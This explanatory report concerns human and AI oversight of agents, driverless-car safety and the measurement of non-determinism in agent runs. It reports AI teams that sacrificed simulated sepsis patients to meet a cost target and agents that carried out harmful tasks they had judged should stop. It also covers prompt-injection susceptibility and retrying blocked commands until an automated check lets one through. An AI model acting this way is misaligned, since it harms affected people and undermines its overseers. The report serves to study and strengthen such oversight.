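People can therefore watch the agent instead of approving its actions when the work is slow or easy to undo, but not when a command is both quick and irreversible. Anthropic's check roughly follows this division. It lets the agent edit files in the project folder freely, because version control keeps the earlier copies, and examines commands that affect anything outside that folder.

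In Yan's study, seeing fewer prompts did not by itself make people more careful in reviewing dangerous commands. A second group of participants wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreach they were shown, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. Part of this gap may exist because the strictest participants had already banned some actions outright, so those never reached a prompt.

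### Driverless cars as a hard case

Driverless cars seem to injure fewer people than human drivers do, which complicates the argument that less human supervision leads to more harm. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. One difficulty with the comparison, which Waymo discusses in its published method, is that the company must report every injury crash, while police never hear about roughly a third of those involving human drivers. Waymo therefore adjusts the human figure upwards. It makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries, which were 92% lower in its data to December 2025.

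On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective changes. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but the state called its freeway operations an "imminent hazard".

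The crash record and the ban are compatible because replacing a human driver with software changes which failures are likely. It eliminates drunk and sleepy driving, which injure a great many people, so total injuries can fall sharply. It also introduces mistakes that human drivers rarely make, such as driving into a closed work zone. These mistakes may have added almost nothing to average harm so far, but they can still be alarming because nobody knows how often they will occur or how bad the worst one will be. Cars with the same software can also repeat the same mistake, so several may enter one closure on the same day.

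The 82% figure doesn't help much in estimating the danger on freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, at least in the data to December 2025. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars now on the road may differ somewhat from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

The comparison has a more basic flaw as a test of autonomy, because a Waymo differs from an ordinary car both in who drives and in whether a person supervises the driving. To isolate the effect of supervision, one would compare the same Waymo with and without a specialist behind the wheel. Even the driverless version has some supervision, because remote staff help cars that run into difficulty. Waymo's record does show that a capable enough system can be safer than a person, even if the lack of supervision makes it less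 safe than it could be. This is compatible with the four premises, which imply only that the same system would do less harm with an effective supervisor.

How far this carries over to general agents depends on the agent. One that performs the same narrow task thousands of times a day could build up a record like Waymo's, especially if its owner knows how often people make mistakes at that task. For an agent with varied tasks, such as writing code and negotiating with suppliers, there is no standard unit like the mile for measuring error rates, and there is hardly any data on how often employees make mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder. General agents also read text from strangers who may want to hijack them. The regulator's response may carry over better than the statistics. California barred Waymo from one kind of road but still let it drive on city streets, and a company could likewise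 withdraw an agent's access to a live database while letting it work unsupervised elsewhere.

### Whether other AI agents can do the checking

If people are too slow or too bored to check agents, other agents might check them instead. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with nine-agent teams that ran on the same model, each with one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible because catching that many cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, which alone brings the average above the limit.

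Teams made up of copies of one model sacrificed more patients to save money than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

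Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not reliably help. They tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everyone, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only in some cases.

They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to attempt a fix when they did. In a regression on the sepsis runs, controlling for these behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker for the news task, where it held consistently for only one model. An AI labelled the behaviours knowing how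 each run had turned out, which might have influenced its judgement, though it had to support each label with a quotation.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one agent safety lead, with the power to change anyone's code. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent in most cases, though Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the news task. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

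These results are compatible with the 89% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automated check blocked, because the check does a different job. It compares one command at a time against a list of forbidden effects, and it can stop the command. A reviewer in a team sees one part of a program, and the danger may only show once all the parts run together. The common factor in the successful cases may be that one agent had a clearly defined safety job and the authority to act on it.

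A separate check can be useful even if it runs on the same model as the agent. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers through the screen, asked models to judge harmful steps that they also faced as agents. Across five configurations, the models answered "stop" on 62% to 97% of the harmful tasks. When acting as agents, they went ahead on 16% to 68% of the tasks where they had answered "stop". But detecting a harmful action achieves little if an inattentive person then decides whether to allow it. In a third version of Yan's experiment, an AI reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

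### Full autonomy or autonomy by degrees

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against removing human control altogether, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Such an agent could override the limits people set for it, and they see no clear benefit that would justify this. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. They answer the objection that artificial general intelligence might help solve problems such as hunger and climate change by arguing that it too should remain under some human control.

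They base their claim that risk rises with autonomy on a value-by-value review of products and earlier research. They conclude that risks to safety, privacy and security increase as people cede control, while efficiency and helpfulness can improve or worsen. The review is a reasonable account of what could go wrong, but it doesn't measure rates of harm with and without supervision. Their definition of full autonomy also concerns what an agent can do more than who supervises it. A coding agent in a sandbox writes and runs its own code, and whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on how well the sandbox confines it.

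Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a strong argument for human control over rare decisions with catastrophic consequences. The people involved had independent information and every reason to pay attention. The example offers much less support for having a person approve every step, because someone who has already answered fifty permission prompts has no independent information and little reason to pay attention to the next one.

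The main alternative is to let autonomy grow as an agent proves reliable, so that people can stop checking work it does well and concentrate on the rest. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, which developers could use when assessing its risks. There are also economic reasons to give agents more autonomy. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check produce about 25% more code changes, although the most productive teams may simply have been the first to adopt it.

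Reliability is hard to prove when the harm is rare. To be 95% confident that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one run in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 runs that represent real use, with no serious harm in any of them. A new model or an added tool could make those runs out of date. Lee and colleagues found that the IBM developers they interviewed lacked reliable ways to assess whether their existing controls worked, so few companies are likely to have evidence of this quality. A certificate earned in one setting would also not necessarily apply in another. Waymo's cars failed in freeway work zones despite their record on city streets. Similarly, a certificate for a single agent would be weak evidence about a team of nine.

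## Non-determinism: its causes and measurement

A tester certifying an agent has to decide how many times to run each task. Once would be enough if the agent always acted the same way, but few agents do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times. It approves the request three times and refuses it twice, although the airline's policy hasn't changed.

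### Variation, error and surprise

People sometimes mistake an agent's sensitivity to wording for randomness. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a booking agent that finds the right flight when the user asks to leave on "Friday morning" but searches the wrong date for "Friday AM". If it makes this mistake every time, its behaviour is deterministic. To distinguish sensitivity to wording from randomness, a tester has to repeat one wording several times before trying others, because two runs with the same wording may also differ.

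Non-determinism is also different from ordinary error. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs on the same 100 tasks. The first solves the same 60 tasks every time, while the second has a 60% chance of solving each task. Their error rates are the same, but only the second agent is non-deterministic. The first is much easier to fix or work around, since its developer can find out which 40 tasks it fails.

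Unpredictability depends on what people know about the agent. The email agent that deletes every message fitting either of two descriptions, when its user meant only those fitting both, might misread the request the same way on every run. It would then be deterministic but still surprise its user. Conversely, people can't predict the next throw of a die, but they know how often each number comes up. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail.

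### Sampling and temperature

The most familiar cause of variation is deliberate. A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the software favours high scores. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, "search" with a score of 2 and "check" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "search" has a 73% chance of being drawn. At 0.5 the chance is 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. In practice, temperature zero means the software always takes the token with the highest score.

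Lowering the temperature to reduce randomness may make an agent worse. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software tasks, using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at 0.2 and at zero. Some agents therefore seem to benefit from randomness. Users can't set the temperature of many reasoning models.

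### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always takes the highest-scoring token rather than sampling at random. In an experiment reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

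The explanation starts with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. A model's scores come from a very large number of additions, and adding in a different order can slightly change the result. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher.

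Rounding doesn't explain why the order of additions changes from one run to the next. For language models, Thinking Machines mostly rejects the common explanation that graphics chips do many additions at once, in an order that depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Its researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result every time.

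The order of addition changes because a server handles requests from many users in batches. Each part of the chip can work through a whole sum when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some parts idle, so the software may split a long sum between several of them and combine the partial totals at the end. This is faster, but it adds the numbers in a different order. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an agent's next action can depend on how many other people are using the same model.

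Such a system is deterministic if its input is defined as every request in the batch, because the same batch always produces the same output. But each user sees only their own request, and its output can vary for no reason they can see.

Besides batch size, another hidden condition is the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips affect a model's responses. The hosting company may also matter. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three models graded the same 200 proofs four times, through a service that sends each request to one of several hosting companies. The standard deviation of the results was 1.1 percentage points for Gemma, which ran almost entirely at one company, and 2.4 points for DeepSeek, which was spread over ten. This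 is weak evidence, since there were only three models and ordinary sampling caused some of the variation.

### Changes outside the model

An agent with a deterministic model could still act differently from one day to the next, because a web page may change, a search may time out, or a user may phrase a reply differently. Many tests of agents include this last kind of variation because a second language model plays the user, as in Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues' *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents.

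Strictly speaking, these are changes in conditions, not non-determinism. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Testers can remove this source of variation in the laboratory by replaying saved copies of web pages, but they can't remove it in real use. A company whose agent refunds one customer and refuses another often can't tell which kind of variation was responsible, because its logs record neither the server load nor what a web page looked like at the time.

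### How one word can change a whole run

Slight differences in wording matter little when the agent goes on to do the same thing, as it often does. But the harness adds everything the model generates to the next step's prompt, so an early difference stays in the model's input for the rest of the run.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced how two runs of one model diverged at temperature zero. The task was to change how Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, handles lists that are split into pages. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run's opening tool call searched a single file and the second's searched a whole folder, so the model worked from different search results in each run. The first run found the right file but broke it by inserting the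 new code in the wrong place, while the second run solved the task.

Runs often diverge early, even at temperature zero. With DeepSWE-preview in the same harness, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1 and by the 56th at temperature zero. Both points fall within the first 1% of a typical run.

The Django case doesn't show that the first different word usually decides the outcome, because it was picked for its opposite results. Two runs can differ in wording and still follow the same plan. An agent can also recover from a bad start, for example if a failed test reveals that the new code is in the wrong place. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more because differences have more time to build up, but they didn't test this.

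### The price of a deterministic model

Thinking Machines eliminated the variation caused by server load by rewriting the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model. Much of that slowdown came from unoptimised software, so it may shrink.

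These routines could also make random sampling repeatable, since a computer's "random" draws are determined by a starting number called a seed. Fixing the seed alone isn't enough. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain on a user's behalf, notes that seeded runs can still differ when the server batches requests.

Only whoever runs the servers can make these changes, so most companies that build agents on a hosted model depend on their supplier to make them. A deterministic model would help these companies reproduce a failure and find its cause. However, web pages would still change, and the model would repeat its mistakes whenever it received the same input. The agent's behaviour would also remain hard to predict, because a small change to the prompt, such as a new date, could still lead to a different series of actions.

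### Counting successes over repeated runs

Since most agents do vary, a single run reveals little about how reliably they can do a task. Two measures summarise repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a tester runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

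pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, and *k* is 3. Of the ten ways to choose three of the five runs, four contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. Only one run failed, so every choice of three runs contains a success, and pass@3 is 100%.

Cubing the success rate gives a pass^3 estimate of 51% in this example. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, Microsoft, 2026) shows that this method overestimates pass^3 on average, because it effectively allows the same successful run to be chosen more than once.

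The tester also has to calculate the measures for each task before averaging them. Suppose two agents both succeed in half of their runs. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^3 of 50%, while one with a 50% chance of solving any task on each run has a pass^3 of 12.5%.

Real agents show large gaps between the two measures. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run in its better harness. It solved 52.9% at least once in five runs, but only 15.5% in all five. A developer who can check the results and retry would care most about the 52.9% figure, while the 15.5% figure is more relevant for an agent that handles the same kind of request every day with nobody checking.

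Total scores can stay steady despite this instability. An agent with an even chance of passing each of 500 tasks would score within about 2 points of 50% in roughly two runs out of three. *MemCode* (2026), a study of memory for agents, reports that total accuracy moved by only 0.84 points over six runs at temperature zero. This is little evidence that individual answers were stable, because some may have changed from right to wrong while others changed from wrong to right.

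Even total scores vary enough between runs to mislead. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. With typical variation, a researcher would need about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per agent to detect a 2-point improvement reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Few researchers run a benchmark that many times. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen combinations of model and harness on planning problems such as scheduling and freight routing, but reported repeated runs for only one of them in its main results.

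Safety figures can be even noisier because they are often based on fewer cases. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, a small Qwen model's overall success rate barely changed over three runs with different seeds, but it obeyed injected instructions 57%, 46% and 47% of the time. The first run alone would have made the model seem distinctly easier to hijack.

Some of the apparent variation may also come from the grader. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), an AI judge graded the same recorded runs three times, with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.95 points. Repeating the whole test, agent runs included, gave a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points. Three repetitions are too few for a precise comparison, but grading alone seems to have varied about as much as the whole test.

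### Consistency of results, steps and costs

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't reward success, so that they could study consistency separately from capability. If *p* is an agent's success rate on one task, its outcome consistency is the average over all *T* tasks of (2p − 1)²:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it. A task solved four times in five scores 0.36, and one solved three times in five scores 0.04. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in the formula, so figures quoted from that version may be out of date.

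The corrected formula still makes agents look more consistent than they are when each task is run only a few times. An agent with an even chance of success should score zero, but over five runs it will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck, so its average score is 0.2. The bias disappears only for tasks that the agent always solves or always fails.

Two runs can also reach the same result through very different steps. Rabanser and colleagues compare steps by how often each type of action occurs and by the order of the actions. To compare order, they count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, then divide by the length of the longer one. If one run consists of search, read, edit, test and another of read, search, edit, test, the frequencies are identical, so the first comparison gives perfect consistency. The second gives 0.5, because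 turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements out of four steps.

A low score for order may be harmless, since reading before searching may work just as well. A high score for frequency does not rule out important differences between runs, because an agent that deletes the right file in one run and the wrong file in the next has used the same types of action both times.

The study measures variation in resource use separately. An agent given the same request twice might use 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on the first run and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on the second. Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each kind of resource use by its mean, average the results, and convert that average to a score between 0 and 1. They include only successful runs, since a failed run may use few resources because the agent gave up.

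### Small gains over two years

Using these measures, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In the second, τ-bench, the agent serves airline customers. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

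Accuracy rose a great deal over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents became noticeably better at judging how likely they were to have succeeded, and broke fewer rules. Outcome consistency stayed low, and even the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order.

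Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more in which one they try. That could explain differences in the order of steps, but it explains differences in results less well, since knowing several good methods shouldn't make an agent fail.

The overall reliability score is also less sensitive to progress than it seems. It averages consistency with predictability and robustness, which covers technical faults, changes in data formats and changes in wording. Most models already handled technical faults and format changes almost as well as possible, so they had little room to improve there. The score also includes consistency of steps and costs, although a better agent has no particular reason to work in a fixed order. The findings on outcome consistency are better evidence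 that agents haven't become steadier.

Another objection to measuring consistency is that sufficiently capable agents will be consistent anyway, since an agent that never fails cannot vary in its results. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. *DataClawEval* (2026), a test of agents that build and repair data systems, provides some independent support for their reply. Two DeepSeek models were competitive with Gemini 3.1 Pro on their best runs, but the gap between pass@3 and pass^3 was 17 to 19 points for the DeepSeek models and only 8 for Gemini.

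But the objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is zero at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The limit also applies to agents that usually fail, so one that succeeds only 10% of the time must score at least 0.64 too.

### Do stronger models vary less?

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) found a much larger benefit from a stronger model. The researchers gave agents 90 cases in which a large online service had failed and asked them to find the component responsible. They ran two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, three times each in two harnesses.

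Luna solved 32% to 36% of the cases in some runs but not in all three, compared with only 7% to 8% for Sol. The share solved at least once was 2 to 7 points higher with Sol. Luna could already solve most of these cases in at least one run, so Sol mainly made the results more consistent. On the outcome consistency scale, this is a rise from about 0.7 to 0.93, although results from three runs and from five are not strictly comparable.

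Milletarì and Kundu found a similar pattern when they compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points across five kinds of business, but the share of tasks it could solve at least once in five or twenty runs hardly changed. Despite the higher average, the trained model did worse on 126 of the 507 tasks, though many of those changes may be noise.

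Other comparisons between weaker and stronger agents point in different directions:

| Source | Measure of variation | Weaker agents | Stronger agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Cases solved in some of three runs but not all | 32–36%, with average success of 69% | 7–8%, with average success of 84–87% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Gap between pass@5 and pass^5 | 37 points, with average success of 34% | 27 points, with average success of 64% |
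| *Unsatz* (2026) | Variance between three runs of a task | 0.054, failing most tasks | 0.125, solving about half |

*Unsatz*, a benchmark of scientific discovery in simulated worlds, gives the clearest case of stronger agents varying more. The two weaker agents were very consistent because they failed most tasks every time. The two leading agents solved about half, the rate at which results can vary most. When they retried a task they had failed, they solved it 12 times out of 40. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the weaker agents ran on all 80 worlds and the leading ones on only 20.

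The success rates in the table probably explain much of the disagreement. An agent usually becomes less consistent when it improves from failing nearly everything to solving half, and more consistent when it improves from 69% to 87%. Larger models in the study by Rabanser and colleagues may often have made the first kind of improvement, particularly on hard tasks. But success rates can't explain all of the disagreement, because we would then expect results to vary most on GAIA's medium tasks and least on its easy and hard ones. Instead, consistency generally rose or fell steadily with difficulty.

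The tasks differ as well. In the October study, each failed online service is a set of saved files with a known cause, so only the agent changes between runs. GAIA uses live web pages and τ-bench uses a simulated customer, and both can introduce variation that no model could remove. Temperature is an unlikely explanation, because Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could and still found low consistency, whereas Bi and colleagues left it at its default.

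Consistency depends on the harness as well as the model, and the coding results in the table compare two models in different harnesses. When Bjarnason and colleagues put the stronger model, Devstral-2, into the weaker model's harness at temperature zero, its average success fell to about 35%. Its pass@5 was then 24.9 points above its pass@1, the largest such gap in the study. Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness per benchmark, so their results don't separate the model's effect from the harness's.

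How far any of these results apply to other tasks depends on how many different tasks the researchers used. Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty in an average success rate:

Variance of the average = τ²/M + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(N × M)

Here *M* is the number of tasks, *N* is the number of runs per task, *ρ* is the true success rate on a task, and τ² measures how much that rate differs between tasks. Extra runs per task shrink only the second part. In the paper's example, with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task, the correct standard error is 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks would give 2.5 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

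The 26 tasks from τ-bench are a small sample by this standard. If the tasks' success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the standard error would be at least 5.7 points no matter how often the agents repeated them. The fall from over 30% to under 10% in the October study is too large to dismiss as noise, since both models faced the same 90 cases. But it comes from two models from one company, tested on one type of problem. The strongest model in that study, GPT-6 Astra, ran only once per case in each harness, so the study doesn't show whether it was even steadier.

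The most plausible reading is that stronger models vary less on tasks they have nearly mastered and can vary more on tasks they have only just become able to do. A company that upgrades its model should then see steadier results if it keeps the same work, but may see no improvement if it uses the upgrade to hand over harder work.

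## Whether variation between runs makes agents more dangerous

An agent can behave consistently and still do harm. Suppose two agents pay a company's invoices. One always sends money to the wrong account when paying certain suppliers, who send 1% of the invoices, and pays everyone else correctly. The other has a 1% chance of getting each invoice wrong. If a wrong payment costs $10,000, each agent costs the company an average of $100 per invoice, although only the second varies between runs.

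The main objection to calling non-determinism an amplifier is that variation on its own only changes which runs go wrong. Removing an effective reviewer, by contrast, raises expected harm directly because more errors take effect. Variation can still add to harm indirectly, if it makes failures harder to prevent or gives attackers more chances. For example, a clerk might notice that an agent always makes mistakes with the same suppliers and pay those suppliers by hand, but this is harder when the mistakes vary between runs.

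Rabanser and colleagues report that safety-critical industries treat variance as a liability even when average performance is acceptable, and that US aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically. Engineers in these industries also generally prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That preference makes sense only if people act on what they expect. If the clerk never looks for a pattern, the first agent's predictability does not help.

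### What a clean test shows

If an agent does something seriously harmful in one run out of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it won't happen in 1,000 test runs, since (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 is about 0.905. In a million uses, it would happen about 100 times.

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/n. After a thousand runs with no failures, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses.

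Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result supports a lower harm rate over a higher one. With 520 test prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so a test of this size provides very little evidence about rare failures.

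None of this arithmetic depends on non-determinism. A deterministic agent that fails on one input in 10,000 would be just as likely to pass the same tests. But a non-deterministic agent can also fail on an input it has already handled correctly. It may pay an invoice correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, even if nothing else has changed, whereas a deterministic agent would repeat the correct payment.

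Repeated runs can produce harmful answers to many requests that a model handles safely in a single run. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models with safety training 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. With one answer per request at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. The figure for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 18%.

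Another model judged whether each answer was harmful, and with so many answers per request, even rare false alarms add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 63% of requests. Olmo's figure was 18%, which suggests that the judge raised false alarms less often than this, at least on Olmo's answers.

Repeating each prompt a few times helps detect behaviour that varies a lot, but not rare failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single answers from Llama-3.1-8B disagreed with the majority of 20 answers to the same prompt about 7.5% of the time. Using three answers per prompt reduced this to 5%. Even the majority can mislead, because a model that answers harmfully 3 times out of 20 counts as safe.

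As Milletarì and Kundu point out, repetitions also can't make up for an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Running 100 invoices 100 times each gives 10,000 runs, but doesn't test how the agent handles a supplier whose invoices aren't among the 100. Applying the rule of three to all 10,000 runs would make the test look far more reassuring than it is. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly warns that correlated errors can make uncertainty look too small.

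### Forecasting failures from small samples

Randomness can also help testers. The share of harmful answers over many tries shows how close an apparently safe request is to getting a harmful answer, which a single try can't show. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this share to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

They first estimate, for each request in a test set, the probability *p* that it produces the harmful behaviour. The riskiest request among a million is likely to be worse than the riskiest among a thousand, and the method predicts how much worse. It converts each probability into a score and assumes that, among the riskiest requests, the scores follow a straight line:

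ψ = −log(−log p)

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one request in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test set, then extend it to a larger *n*.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their misuse tests, the forecast for the riskiest request was too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast is much better than concluding from 900 clean answers that nothing will happen. The method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and they tried it only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They also studied single answers, and repeating an agent's hour-long run hundreds of times would take far more time and computation.

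Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by making failures more common. They alter the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, sample from that version, and correct for the change. If the less safe version is 50 times as likely as the real model to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one fiftieth of a failure. With this method, they estimated failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, a company that uses a hosted model usually can't alter it this way. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request, and innocent rewording sometimes changed the rate by several orders of magnitude.

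### Attackers and agents that try again

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per try, that chance is about 63% for 100 tries and about 95% for 300.

Making an agent deterministic is weak protection against attackers, because the same attack always gets the same result but an attacker can easily change a few words between tries. Suppose one attack text in a hundred works on such an agent, and works every time. An attacker who repeats a single text 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while one who tries 100 different texts has a 63% chance. In Jones and colleagues' tests, the overall chance of extracting harmful information could be high even when no single request routinely produced it. Limiting how many tries a stranger gets works whether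 or not the agent's behavior varies between runs.

An agent can also resubmit a command after an automated check blocks it. The check that Anthropic tested on Claude Code let through 11% of dangerous commands. If those misses were random, at least one of ten tries at the same command would get through about 69% of the time. Retrying would make no difference if the check always missed the same commands. Variation can increase harm directly in this way, although the variation is in the safeguard, not the agent. A harness can prevent this by recording each refusal and applying it to identical commands.

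### Finding causes and keeping watch

A failure that occurs in one run out of 100 takes about 300 runs to reproduce with 95% confidence. After trying a fix, the developer needs about 300 more runs without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is now below 1%. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, both numbers rise to about 30,000. A deterministic failure takes one run to reproduce and one to check the fix, if the developer has the exact input.

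Good logs help because a developer can read what happened without reproducing it. But the cause may not be obvious from the log. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. The first tool call didn't predict which runs would succeed. Halfway through, both groups were still following a standard series of steps about equally closely. On average, then, a developer would find no early mistake that set the failed runs apart. The two Django runs described earlier, which diverged at their first tool call, seem to be an exception.

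These difficulties let a known fault stay in use for longer and can lead a developer to think a fix has worked when the failure just hasn't happened again yet, but they don't make any single run more harmful. Variation also complicates audits, as Rabanser and colleagues note, because an auditor who has approved the steps in one run can't assume that the next run will take the same ones.

Users have to judge an agent from even fewer runs. Someone who has watched an agent prepare the same weekly report correctly for a year has seen about 50 clean runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. People tend to relax much sooner, as the programmers did in Dissanayake and colleagues' study of hidden defects.

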